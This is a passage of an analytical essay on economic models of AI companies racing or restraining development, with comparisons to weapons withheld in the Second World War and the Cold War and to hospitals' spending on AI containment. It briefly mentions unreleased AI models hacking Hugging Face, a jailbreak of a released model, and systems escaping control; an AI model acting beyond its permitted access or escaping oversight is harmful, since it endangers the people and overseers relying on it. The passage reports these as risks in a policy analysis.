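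Gan also calculates what happens if one developer cuts its research and the other two can respond. All three start at 50 percent.

| Restrained developer's research | Rivals' research | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three made the same cut | Share of the common rule's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

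The rivals do slow down, but it makes little difference. Under Gan's formulas, a cut from 50 to 35 percent delays their arrival by only about two months, because computing power keeps growing. Even if the rivals had not responded, the deepest cut would have lowered the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 61 percent. Their response lowers it by only four more points.

The restrained developer would also bear most of the burden of producing this benefit. Its chance of winning the prize would fall from a third to about 1 percent. Its expected value would drop by about a fifth, even after accounting for its better chance of avoiding catastrophe, while each rival's would roughly double. A company with shareholders would find that loss hard to justify to them.

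When one developer slows down, its rivals may slow down or speed up. Each rival becomes more likely to win, and extra speed improves its odds by more than before because it has fewer serious competitors. But the rival also expects to be richer, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe. Gan shows that, for a small cut in one developer's speed, the rivals slow down if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2) and speed up if it is smaller, where Π is the value of the prize and B is what each developer is worth without it.

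For rivals to slow down, the prize has to be worth more than three times B with three developers, more than eight times B with four, and more than 15 times B with five. Gan's main case sets the prize at exactly three times B, so a small cut by one developer would have no effect on rivals. As more companies reach the front of the field, a modest slowdown by one becomes more likely to make the others speed up.

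All these numbers are hypothetical. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, while the median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 percent. The survey estimates are not conditional on a full-speed race, so lower figures are to be expected. If the chance of catastrophe is 25 percent, the hurdle falls to 1.7 percent a month, which is still about seven times the hurdle under a common rule.

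The contest's 7.5 points also come from an assumption rather than a measurement. Gan assumes that racing developers use half their computing power for research and chooses κ to produce that share. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, no value of κ can produce it, because impatience and divided responsibility alone would lead developers to use more than half.

### Restraint backed by the threat of a race

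In Gan's model, developers choose a pace once and cannot react to one another later. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. A firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and in society's preparations, rises steadily but more slowly than the capability of a firm at full speed. There is no danger unless a firm's capability exceeds the threshold, in which case both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

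Racing means developing at full speed whatever happens. Pacing means that firms tied at the threshold advance only as fast as the threshold rises. If one firm is ahead, it may wait while the other catches up.

Whether pacing can last depends on how the danger compares with the profit from going faster. Fudenberg and Koh express the danger of racing as a single rate, the effective hazard. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own full-speed development increases its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's full-speed development shrinks that profit. Let g be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed.

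If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), both firms earn more when both race than when both pace, and pacing collapses. If it is above (1 − g)α, a leader does better to slow down for a while even if its rival keeps racing, so racing cannot last. Between these two values, either pacing or racing can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1, g is one half and the effective hazard is 0.9, which is between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. Each firm's future is worth 0.345 per unit of current profit if both race and, by their formula, 0.400 if both pace. But a leader that slows down against a rival that never does gets only 0.340. Both firms would therefore do better if both paced, but neither gains by starting alone if it expects the other to race.

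The firms can sustain pacing without a government by threatening to race. Each paces as long as the other does, and both race forever if either breaks away. The threat is credible because racing is the best reply to a rival that is racing. A firm considering breaking away has to weigh the extra profit against a dangerous race that it can't end. Under Gan's assumptions, a voluntary pledge to go slowly would fail because a firm that broke it would face no such retaliation.

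Greater danger therefore favors restraint in this model, as do faster safety progress and more patient firms. But if the leader starts far above the safety threshold, waiting for safety to catch up would take so long that both firms prefer to race. Amodei complained in September that capabilities were outrunning safety work, so today's developers may already be in this position. The danger depends only on the more capable firm, so a pause by the one behind doesn't reduce it.

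### Restraint that rivals cannot see

A firm can retaliate only against a breach that it notices. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag between building a more capable model and deploying it. A rival learns of the model only when it is deployed, so during the lag a firm can race in secret while its rival keeps to the slower pace, and by the time the rival finds out, the firm has a lead that it will keep.

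The table applies their formulas to the example above, with a constant hazard whenever the leader is above the threshold. One unit of time is how long a racing firm would take to double its profit if its rival stood still.

| Chance of disaster during one doubling of profit | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 13% | None |
| 19% | 0.25 doublings |
| 24% | 1 doubling |
| 27% | 1.8 doublings |
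| 34% | Any length |

If profit would double in a year, for example, pacing could hold with a one-year lag in detecting progress at a 24 percent chance of disaster, but with only a three-month lag at 19 percent. The firms in this example discount the future heavily, so the figures illustrate the pattern but don't estimate how long a real company could hide its progress.

To outsiders, a developer that withholds a model but keeps working on its successor looks much like one that is racing in secret. Delaying release also means that rivals learn about the model later. Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell, so each has good reason to suspect the other of a hidden lead. To persuade rivals to slow down, a developer would have to let them see its internal progress.

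The model is too optimistic in treating a capability as harmless until a firm deploys it. Unreleased OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face. Withheld models can add to the danger during the lag and also make restraint harder to sustain.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside a company, such as METR's, could shorten the lag, but for that to work, rivals would have to learn what the evaluators find and believe it. Even a company that welcomes the evaluators has commercial reasons to keep the findings confidential.

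Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about information, finding the least danger when no team knows anyone's capability. Their teams choose once, so learning that a rival is close only encourages them to take risks, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use the same knowledge to punish a breach. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk (2025)* partly supports both views. In its model, verifying research slows the race during development but makes the final stage unstable, when a firm could still break away and deploy first.

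In *Racing to Ruin*, published a month before their model of pacing, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied firms that can stop but never restart. When the danger is high, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival does. If news of a stop travels slowly, both may race until disaster, because the first to stop would be exposed for a long time to a rival that is still racing. Faster news shortens that exposure, but it can also give each firm a reason to wait for proof that the other has stopped. If each strongly suspects that the other will never stop, both race however fast news travels.

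AI executives have described their position in similar terms. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. A developer risks less with a pause it can end, such as Anthropic's delay of pretraining, than with a permanent stop, but rivals have less reason to rely on a pause that is easy to end.

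### A commitment to safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives a more hopeful account of unilateral restraint. It models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm has limited resources, so spending on safety slows it down. According to a summary by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), if one firm convincingly commits to more safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all the firms can end up better off.

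An example, not taken from the paper, shows how this could work. Two firms each split their resources between speed and safety. A firm's chance of winning is its share of their total speed spending. The chance that the winner's AI causes a disaster equals the fraction of its own resources that the winner spent on speed. A firm gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and nothing otherwise. Without any commitment, each firm spends a third of its resources on speed.

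| Committed firm's speed share | Rival's speed share | Chance of disaster | Value to committed firm | Value to rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% (no commitment) | 33% | 33% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 28% | 32% | 30% | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| 10% | 23% | 19% | 0.27 | 0.54 |

The rival slows down because it already has a good chance of beating a slower opponent. More speed would add little to that chance and would make the rival's own AI more dangerous. If the rival had stayed at 33 percent, a commitment to 10 percent would have lowered the chance of disaster only to 28 percent, so the rival's slowdown accounts for most of the benefit.

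A small commitment to restraint makes both firms slightly better off. A large one improves safety far more, but it leaves the committed firm worse off and benefits the rival. A firm may therefore offer much less restraint than the public would want, even though rivals can respond well to it.

The commitment also has to be hard to reverse. Once the rival has settled at 23 percent, the committed firm could raise its value from 0.27 to almost 0.40 by quietly going back to about 30 percent on speed. A rival that expects this will not slow down as much. A company can easily rewrite a promise that only it enforces, as Anthropic did when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy to make delay depend partly on its competitors.

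Commitments may not be enough in a crowded market. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that total spending on speed rises with the number of firms. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A firm that drops out still suffers if another causes a disaster, so it still has reason to try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a similar "suicide region", in which firms deploy as fast as possible despite expecting a loss, because even a small chance of controlling the technology is better than coming second and having none.

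### Rivals' response to a withheld release

These models mostly concern how fast developers build AI, but many of the recent decisions were about when to release it. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can release a possibly unsafe technology now or test it privately and decide later. The first to release gains a larger share of the market. Releasing also reveals whether the technology is safe, and the rival learns from this because the two technologies have similar flaws.

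If a firm learns more from private testing than from watching its rival's release, then the rival's release makes the firm more eager to release too. Choi and colleagues attribute this to fear of missing out. In that case, withholding a model should make the rival less eager to release. But if private tests are poor, each firm would like the other to release first and discover the problems. A rival can't learn from a model that is withheld, which could give it more reason to release its own.

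Developers test much more than they used to, but outsiders found the jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 only days after its release. A release can therefore still show rivals something that private tests would miss. They have to weigh that against the customers they would lose by waiting.

### Why the models disagree

The three main 2026 models differ in when developers choose their pace and in how slowing down makes AI safer.

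| Model | When developers choose | How slowing down helps safety | Rivals' response to one developer's restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan | Once, all together | Gives a fixed level of safety research more time | They slow somewhat after a large cut, but can speed up after a small one |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Continuously, as they see each other's progress | Lets independent safety progress catch up | They hold back too if the danger is high enough and they expect restraint to last |
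| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | After seeing a rival's commitment | Frees resources for safety | They slow down if the commitment is credible |

Fudenberg and Koh assume that developers continually adjust to one another, as real developers do. But they also assume that firms know where the safety threshold is, and real developers disagree about that. One developer could sincerely believe it was pacing itself while its rival saw a breach, and the race that was meant only as a threat would begin by mistake.

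The assumption of fixed resources is less realistic for companies that can raise billions of dollars or take computing power from customers. They can spend more on safety without slowing down, so their rivals may have no slowdown to respond to. In Gan's model, a developer spends the same amount on safety regardless of its speed, and the computing power it saves by slowing down goes to customers. The model probably understates what a developer could achieve alone, since Anthropic moved staff to safety work when it delayed pretraining.

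The models also differ in which developers create risk. In Gan's model every developer adds to it, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's only the most capable one does. The accidents of summer 2026 involved AI systems from several companies, which fits Gan's assumption better. But if the greatest danger comes from the first system to escape control altogether, the leading developer's choices would matter most.

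The effect of adding competitors also depends on the model's details. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) studied players whose activity becomes catastrophic above an unknown threshold, and found that extra players make everyone less reckless. The most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can last, so a cautious company could not make the race safer by caring more about safety. In Polborn's later model with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, however, extra firms increase the risk.

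Rivals will not necessarily exploit a developer's restraint, but the developer can't count on them to match it. A developer probably has the most influence when it is one of two or three leaders, makes a large cut in development itself, and lets rivals verify the cut. Most restraint so far has involved holding back a release or pausing briefly, and rivals could verify little of the work that continued inside the company.

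### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, the President and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan describes four layers of safety controls in the accord: each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, keep an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards.

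The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. It also doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, so it does not slow the race in Gan's model. Each developer still gains as much from speeding up, and its hurdle stays at about 8.3 percent a month. The audits could reduce the danger by improving safety work, though developers in the model offset part of that gain by racing faster. The accord allows its four layers to become law later, but companies would still be free to choose their own speed.

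On Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions, the accord could do more if it made internal progress visible. Its first layer requires each company to monitor its models' capabilities, which a rival would need to know to detect a hidden lead. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish the audit results. They could share some of the results at their regular meetings, though Gan notes that these may raise antitrust concerns. Developers outside the accord, including the Chinese companies behind the best open-weight models, would not have to reveal anything.

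An outside auditor could also make a commitment to safety more credible, which matters most in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. The accord contains little of this kind for an auditor to verify, because no company promises in it to move resources from speed to safety. A company that wanted its rivals to slow down could make that promise itself and ask its auditor to report publicly on whether the company kept it.

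## Weapons and discoveries held back in war and the Cold War

In the race models, a rival catches up by working faster, but it can also catch up by getting hold of a device and copying it. Both sides worried about this throughout the Second World War. If a bomber crashed or a shell failed to explode, the enemy could recover a secret device almost intact. Using a device within the enemy's reach could therefore cause a breach without any intruder.

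Radar designers on both sides had to accept that the enemy would eventually capture their latest set, according to *The introduction of OBOE and H2S into RAF Bomber Command*. Commanders therefore had to decide when using a device was worth losing it to the enemy.

### Window

British experimenters used the code name Window for strips of metallized paper that fill a radar screen with false echoes when aircraft drop them in bundles. German guns and night fighters increasingly relied on radar, so in April 1942 the Air Staff asked to use Window and the Chiefs of Staff agreed. Webster and Frankland (1961), in *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945*, report that an American representative then worried about the defense of the Panama Canal. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, pointed out that German bombers could use Window against British night fighters. In May officials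 postponed its use until someone had studied this risk.

The secret soon leaked. Airmen gossiped about Window, and it inspired a newspaper cartoon. By the end of October British intelligence was certain that Germany understood the principle. Henry Tizard, another scientific adviser, thought this settled the argument in favour of using it. Sholto Douglas, who led Fighter Command, still objected because German bombers could use it against his fighters' radar. According to the RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window*, Germany had considered such a device but not pursued it, in case the British used it too.

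By 1943 Germany had become more vulnerable to bombing than Britain. The Air Ministry thought Germany could send at most 75 to 100 long-range bombers against England in a single effort, while Bomber Command could send almost 800 in a night. Charles Portal, the head of the air force, estimated that if both sides had used Window from April 1, Britain might have saved 230 bombers by mid-July and Germany 16. The Chiefs of Staff put the British figure at 286, a quarter of Bomber Command's front-line strength, but they had still waited for the invasion of Sicily. Herbert Morrison, the minister in charge of civil defense, remained afraid for British cities until Churchill took personal responsibility for the decision on July 15.

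Bomber Command first dropped Window over Hamburg on July 24, 1943, almost 15 months after the Chiefs of Staff first agreed to its use. It lost 12 of the 791 aircraft on that raid, or 1.5 percent, compared with 4.7 percent in its previous campaign, against the Ruhr. Webster and Frankland call this success "a grave verdict" on the delays.

The advantage shrank quickly. German pilots began searching for bombers by eye over the burning target, while other aircraft dropped flares to light them up. On August 31, just over five weeks after Hamburg, 47 of the 622 aircraft sent to Berlin (7.6 percent) did not return, according to the Government of Canada's *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After*, though Berlin was a long flight away and heavily defended. In November, Germany modified a radar to tell moving bombers from almost motionless foil, according to Weapons and Warfare.

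Over the four months from Hamburg to mid-November, Bomber Command's losses averaged 4.1 percent. If they had stayed at 4.7 percent, it would have lost about 100 more aircraft. That figure probably understates how many aircraft Window saved, because losses had been rising and many of the new targets were farther away. But the Chiefs' figure of 286 is probably too high, because they assumed that Window would have kept working at full strength from April to July. Fear of copying was not the only cause of the delay. A conference in April 1943 found that factories were making too little Window, and in the wrong size.

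German bombers later dropped foil of their own (Price, 1985, *The Evolution of Electronic Warfare Equipment and Techniques in the USA*). They achieved little with it against England or in the Mediterranean.

### The cavity magnetron

The cavity magnetron, which British physicists developed in 1940, generates powerful radio waves only a few centimeters long. Waves this short allow a radar small enough for an aircraft to show the ground below in some detail. *The magnetron and the beginnings of the microwave age* (Brittain, 1985) reports that Britain hesitated to show the design even to the United States, for fear that it would reach German intelligence. A British mission still took a magnetron to the United States in the autumn of 1940.

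In late 1941 British engineers began work on H2S, a radar that would help bombers find targets through cloud. The government refused to let magnetrons fly over occupied Europe, so the engineers also developed a version that used a klystron, a different source of radio waves. The klystron was attractive for political reasons, because a captured one would have led German engineers toward a dead end.

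The astronomer Bernard Lovell, who worked on H2S, said in interviews for Web of Stories that American officials objected in the autumn of 1942, when they learned that Britain planned to use the magnetron over enemy territory. He said permission came at the end of January 1943, when the Soviet army defeated the Germans at Stalingrad. Germany was now retreating, so it presumably had less time to benefit from copying the magnetron.

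Germany obtained an H2S radar set within days, when a Stirling bomber carrying one crashed near Rotterdam. German officials formed a committee of experts with broad powers, which first met on February 22. Bauer (2009), in *The German Wartime Struggle to catch up with Allied Power Magnetron Technology*, calls this speed unprecedented for wartime Germany. An engineer who had collected the wreckage for the German company Telefunken told Lovell after the war that the find had not particularly surprised him. By Lovell's account, German engineers had known about the magnetron but had not used it.

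Having the set did not quickly give Germany an equal radar. Germany's more useful response was Naxos, a receiver that picked up H2S signals and so helped fighters find the bombers sending them. Weapons and Warfare dates Naxos to January 1944, 11 months after the crash. To build a receiver, German engineers needed to know the wavelength but did not have to mass-produce magnetrons.

Lovell, in *My paper on the story of the magnetron*, estimates that secrecy delayed the equipment by six months. He thinks this made little difference to Bomber Command, which had other navigation aids by then, but Coastal Command needed the same kind of radar to find submarines, whose receivers could not detect the new wavelength. He calculated that Britain lost almost a million tons of merchant shipping because of the delay, though he acknowledged that this was "just calculation". He had also helped to build the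 withheld equipment. If he is even roughly right, the delay did the most damage in the Atlantic, where a crashed aircraft would usually have sunk before the enemy could recover its radar.

### The proximity fuze

A proximity fuze is a small radio device in a shell that senses a nearby target and detonates the shell without a direct hit. American naval gunners used it against Japanese aircraft in January 1943, according to *Proximity fuse use prior to the Bulge* (Ross, 2013). Duds fired at sea sank, so the enemy was unlikely to recover one.

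General Henry Arnold and other leaders of the US Army Air Forces feared that Germany would copy the fuze and shoot down American bombers with it. Allen reports that the Combined Chiefs of Staff, who directed British and American strategy, banned it anywhere the enemy could recover and study it. In June 1944 gunners in England began using it against V-1 flying bombs. Most of the heavy guns stood along the coast, so duds fell into the sea, according to a discussion titled *Could proximity fuses have halted the bomber offensive against Germany in 1944?*

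General Eisenhower wanted the fuze for his artillery as well, because a shell that bursts above the ground is far deadlier to infantry than one that buries itself first. His gunners first used it in December 1944, during the Battle of the Bulge, almost two years after the navy. By then the German offensive had made the need urgent, and a German copy would probably have come too late to matter. Allied soldiers had fought through Italy and Normandy without the fuze, and no one knows how many of them it would have saved.

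German engineers worked on at least 30 proximity fuze designs, but none entered service, according to doc.surf's *Proximity fuze*. They already had the idea, so a captured shell would mainly have saved them time.

Jamming the fuze was easier than copying it. An American engineer named Salisbury took two weeks to build a jammer that made the fuzes explode about 4,000 feet from their targets instead of 40, according to WW2DB's *VT fuze file photo*. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, kept the jammer even more secret than the fuze because he thought the military would never use a weapon so easy to defeat. Some of the people weighing the risk of a German copy may therefore not have known that jamming was a quicker threat.

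### Relative vulnerability and copying time

A simple calculation, not taken from any of these histories, shows why the same fear was a poor reason to hold back Window in 1943 but a better one to hold back the fuze. Suppose a device is worth g a month to the side that has it first, and the enemy's copy would do that side h of harm a month. The enemy needs T months to make the copy, and the war has W months left. If W is at least T, the net gain from starting now is:

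g · W − h · (W − T)

When g is greater than h, it is best to start immediately. On Portal's figures, Window was worth about 14 times as much to Britain as to Germany, so Britain had nothing to gain by waiting. In 1940, when the Luftwaffe was attacking British cities in force, h would have been much larger. Arthur Harris, who led Bomber Command from 1942, later wrote that using Window in 1940 would have been idiotic.

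When an enemy's copy of a device would do more harm each month (h) than the device itself brings in gains (g), the best time to start using the device is T months before the end of the war, where T is the time the enemy needs to copy it. The copy then arrives too late to use. If g is 1, h is 2 and T is 12 months, starting 12 months before the end gains 12, starting 18 months before gains 6, and starting 24 months before gains nothing.

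The fuze probably belongs in this group, since the Allies were sending huge bomber fleets over Germany and German bombers had become rare over Allied territory. The war in Europe ended in May 1945, less than five months after the Battle of the Bulge began, so if a German copy would have taken a year, the Allies could have released the fuze in May 1944, in time for Normandy. But they did not know when the war would end, and releasing the fuze too early would have put their own bombers at risk.

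The formula also treats g as constant, but Window lost much of its value within weeks, before Germany had made much use of foil itself. When an enemy can counter a device quickly and is slow to copy it, a commander has less reason to fear the copy but also less to gain from the device.

### American secrecy about graphite

Withholding can also be an attempt to slow a rival's research. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions since 1933, and Weart writes that nobody else worked on these problems for over five years. In 1939 Szilard asked Frédéric Joliot, a physicist in Paris, to keep results on neutrons from uranium private, but Joliot published his. Szilard also disagreed with Enrico Fermi, his colleague in New York, about what caution required. In *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalls that Fermi wanted to play down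 the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard himself wanted to assume it would happen and take precautions.

A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Graphite was cheap, while heavy water, the main alternative, was very scarce. In early 1940 the US Army and Navy provided $6,000 for materials to test how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*. Fermi's measurements were encouraging. Szilard urged him not to publish them, and George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia University, agreed with Szilard.

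In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen tested graphite in Germany and found that it absorbed too many neutrons. Germany relied on heavy water instead and never built a working reactor. In the popular version of the story, Bothe made a mistake that German scientists would have caught if Fermi had published his figure, so Szilard's secrecy kept Germany from an inexpensive way to make plutonium.

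*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) rejects much of this. Physicists in both countries used a wrong value for how carbon scatters neutrons, so all their wartime absorption figures were unreliable. The Americans succeeded because they could make graphite from exceptionally pure petroleum coke. Bothe's sample contained more boron, a strong neutron absorber, than any graphite Fermi considered, and it really was unsuitable. On this account, Germany gave up graphite for sensible reasons to do with materials and wartime priorities.

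Fermi's figure could still have helped German physicists by showing them what purer graphite could do. But one of them, Wilhelm Hanle, worked out in 1941 that impurities were the problem, and Germany stayed with heavy water anyway. Germany would also have needed to start a plutonium program around mid-1940 to have even a small chance of building a few bombs by 1944. Secrecy may have denied Germany a useful clue, but it probably did little to keep Germany from building a bomb.

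The secrecy was also incomplete. In June 1940 an American journal published the discovery of element 93, a step toward plutonium, and British scientists protested. Open publication in the United States had stopped by the end of the year. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American papers on fission had disappeared from the journals, took this as a sign of secret research, and wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb.

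### The American renunciation of biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered American stocks destroyed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had wanted to keep the option of using them, while Defense Secretary Melvin Laird favored giving it up. The weapons were unpredictable in battle, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The biologist Matthew Meselson also argued, in terms similar to the case against releasing the fuze, that a country with a large nuclear arsenal had little use for a cheap weapon of mass destruction, and that developing one would show poorer countries how to do the same.

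The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, made this unilateral restraint a common rule. Members promised not to develop, produce or stockpile the weapons, but the treaty did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed and then secretly expanded its program, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but learned the scale of the program only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected in 1989.

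American restraint didn't stop the Soviet program, but it may not have encouraged it either. The program was decades old by 1969 and might have grown whatever Nixon did. Ken Alibek, one of its leaders, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. If his account is right, the Soviet Union was responding to an American program that no longer existed, and inspections might have helped both sides. The United States still gained something, because giving up weapons it did not expect to need also removed the risk of an accident like Sverdlovsk at its own production plants.

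### The five cases compared

| Case | Delay to the rival | Rival's response | Could the rival see the restraint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window | Little, since Germany already understood it | Held back its own foil, then adapted within about five weeks of Hamburg | Yes, because foil shows up on radar |
| Magnetron | About six months, by Lovell's estimate | Formed an expert committee within weeks and had a receiver in 11 months | No |
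| Proximity fuze | Up to two years | Pursued many designs, none of which saw service | No |
| Graphite | Probably little | Chose heavy water, largely for lack of pure graphite | Only through missing papers |
| Biological weapons | None that is known | Expanded in secret | Partly, but Soviet officials doubted it |

Withholding worked best for the proximity fuze, partly because Germany never fielded one. The Allies also restricted where gunners could fire it, which denied Germany a sample but kept much of the benefit at sea and along the English coast. A similar rule allowing the magnetron over the Atlantic but not over Germany could have saved ships at little risk.

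Britain and Germany both held back Window, foil strips that jammed radar, for longer than anyone had planned, though they had no agreement to do so. Each side could be sure of noticing the first night the other dropped foil, and could respond by dropping its own. Work in a secret laboratory isn't visible in this way, so the Soviet Union could violate the biological weapons treaty for years before anyone was sure, even though the treaty was legally binding.

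### Cases that leave few records

Historians can estimate the losses caused by delaying Window because Britain eventually used it, which lets them compare losses before and after Hamburg. They cannot make that comparison for a weapon that goes unused throughout a war. Germany made thousands of tons of the nerve agent tabun but never used it, partly because its leaders wrongly believed that the Allies had nerve agents too. That restraint probably saved a great many lives, but historians have no loss rates from which to estimate how many.

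Secrecy also hides the records. Price notes that the main details of American electronic warfare stayed classified after the war until officials lifted the restrictions in the 1960s and 1970s. A project abandoned early may survive only as a line in a budget. If a withheld device never mattered, few people have reason to look for its files.

Famous cases are therefore a poor sample. People remember Window because the delay looked foolish afterward, and counting such cases would make withholding seem to fail more often than it does. Other cases make withholding seem more effective than it was. Szilard's secrecy became famous because Germany failed to build a reactor, and for decades many writers gave it credit that belonged mostly to American coke. The five cases can show how withholding succeeds or fails, but not how often it does either.

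### Stolen devices and stolen models

Someone who steals an AI model's weights gets the result of expensive research without paying for it, much as German engineers did at Rotterdam. Relative vulnerability matters here too, since a country whose banks and hospitals all run on networked software has more to fear from a stolen hacking model than a country with few networks. A rival may also develop the same capability without stealing anything, like Germany with foil or the two students who rebuilt GPT-2.

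The analogy is weakest on copying time. German engineers who had a magnetron still needed factories, materials and months of testing. A thief with a model's weights can duplicate them at almost no cost and run the model as soon as enough computers are available. T is then close to zero, and under the formula, the original owner gets almost no head start. Stolen weights do go out of date, however, and they don't include everything the developer knows about training the next model. There is also no equivalent of the end of the war, after which a copy would stop mattering, so a developer can't wait for that point.

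Britain knew when a bomber carrying H2S radar did not return, but a company may not notice that its model weights have been stolen, because it still has its own copy.

The largest difference between these cases and AI is in what withholding protects. Not flying the magnetron over Germany kept it out of German hands, but canceling a model's release does not protect its weights from theft. Selling access to the model is a little like firing proximity fuzes only over the sea, where the enemy could not recover them, because customers never get the weights. Publishing the weights is closest to dropping radar-jamming foil over Hamburg, because anyone can then get a copy.

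## What withholding does to spending on safety

Withholding gives an organization time to make a system safer, but it can also remove the reason to do so. A hospital that turns down a risky agent doesn't have to protect it. In Choi's healthcare example, the hospital would spend 1.00 on AI security if it adopted the new agent, but spends nothing while it keeps the old system.

That spending goes to monitoring and incident response, which a firm can adjust from year to year, but containment takes years to build. A hospital that refuses the new system today still has a reason to improve containment if that would let it adopt the system later.

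### What better containment is worth

Choi's hospital has a breach-loss magnitude (λ) of 2 and can choose between an old system with capability 0.5 and a new one with capability 2. Suppose it could halve λ by separating its data and limiting what each agent can open. The table shows what halving λ would be worth, before the cost of the work, to three hospitals that differ only in which system they may use. The figures follow from Choi's formula, in which AI is worth half the square of the best deployment level, but Choi does not make this comparison.

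| System the hospital may use | Value at λ = 2 | Value at λ = 1 | Gain from halving λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| New system only | 0.50 | 2.36 | 1.86 |
| Either system | 1.13 | 2.36 | 1.23 |
| Old system only | 1.13 | 2.00 | 0.88 |

Halving λ raises the best level of deployment from 1.00 to 2.17 with the new system and from 1.50 to 2.00 with the old one. The hospital that can choose between the systems gains a third less than the one committed to the new system, because it was already avoiding the worst effects of its weak controls by keeping the old system. It gains more than the hospital that will never upgrade, because better containment makes the new system worth adopting.

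The extra reward comes late, however, because by Choi's formulas the hospital upgrades only once λ has fallen to about 1.2. Work that lowers λ from 2 to 1.5 is worth 0.68 to a hospital committed to the new system but only 0.41 to one that can keep the old system. Managers who judge security projects one at a time could therefore reject them all, even if the projects together would make the upgrade worthwhile.

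### Why firms leave weaknesses unrepaired

The cost of containment tends to rise steeply. A hospital can close unused accounts in an afternoon, but splitting up a network that its departments have shared for 20 years may take a long time and interrupt their work. Choi adds that departments may resist limits on access and that managers find it hard to audit what AI systems are authorized to do when those systems change quickly.

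In an extension of the model, the firm chooses how far to lower λ, at a cost that grows with the square of the reduction. It should stop when the next small improvement costs as much as it saves. Suppose that halving λ would cost 2.00, slightly more than the 1.86 it is worth to the hospital committed to the new system. That hospital would lower λ from 2 to about 1.6, and a hospital keeping the old system would lower it only to 1.8. Both would knowingly leave weaknesses in place, which Choi calls "rational security debt".

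A hospital that considers only the systems on sale today may accumulate too much of this debt. If the new system had a capability of 5 instead of 2, halving λ would be worth 4.82 to a hospital free to choose, and the work would easily pay for itself. But a hospital that starts the work only when such a system arrives will not have the controls ready in time. Subsidies or minimum standards for containment could bring the work forward.

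### Losses that fall on outsiders

A firm can hold back on AI and still use more of it than is good for everyone else. With the new system, the financial firm in Choi's example would choose a deployment level of 1.84. If outsiders lose as much from a breach as the firm does (e = 1), a regulator who could only limit deployment would set it at 0.26.

Under Choi's formulas, a regulator who could also set security spending would allow deployment of 0.53, about twice as much as one who could only limit deployment, because it would require more than twice as much security per unit of deployment. Limits on use have to be stricter when no one can require the firm to secure the AI it uses.

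In Choi's example, the financial firm narrowly prefers its old system, which it would deploy at 1.88, while the regulator would allow 1.25. Refusing the upgrade therefore closes much, but not all, of the gap between the firm's interest and the public's. Choi picked the values of e for illustration, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Better containment can leave outsiders worse off if the firm responds by using more AI. When Choi's hospital halves λ and upgrades, its own expected breach loss rises from 1.50 to 3.07, but it still gains 1.23 from the change. Choi sets e at 1.5 for healthcare, so the expected loss to patients and other outsiders rises by 2.36, from 2.25 to 4.61. If the hospital halved λ but kept the old system, their expected loss would fall to 1.50. λ would have to fall to about 0.2, a tenth of its starting value, for the hospital to run the new system without increasing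 outsiders' expected loss.

This complicates Choi's recommendation that policy should favor containment over limits on deployment. Containment makes each use of AI less dangerous, and the firm then decides how much more AI to use. It may use too much unless it also has to account for outsiders' losses.

### Pauses tied to safeguards

Developers face a choice between making a model safer and keeping it off the market. According to Johnson, Amodei said a government could slow AI development by limiting the computing power companies use for AI research, or by blocking the training and deployment of new models until their safeguards improve. He said he was open to both but preferred the second because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology.

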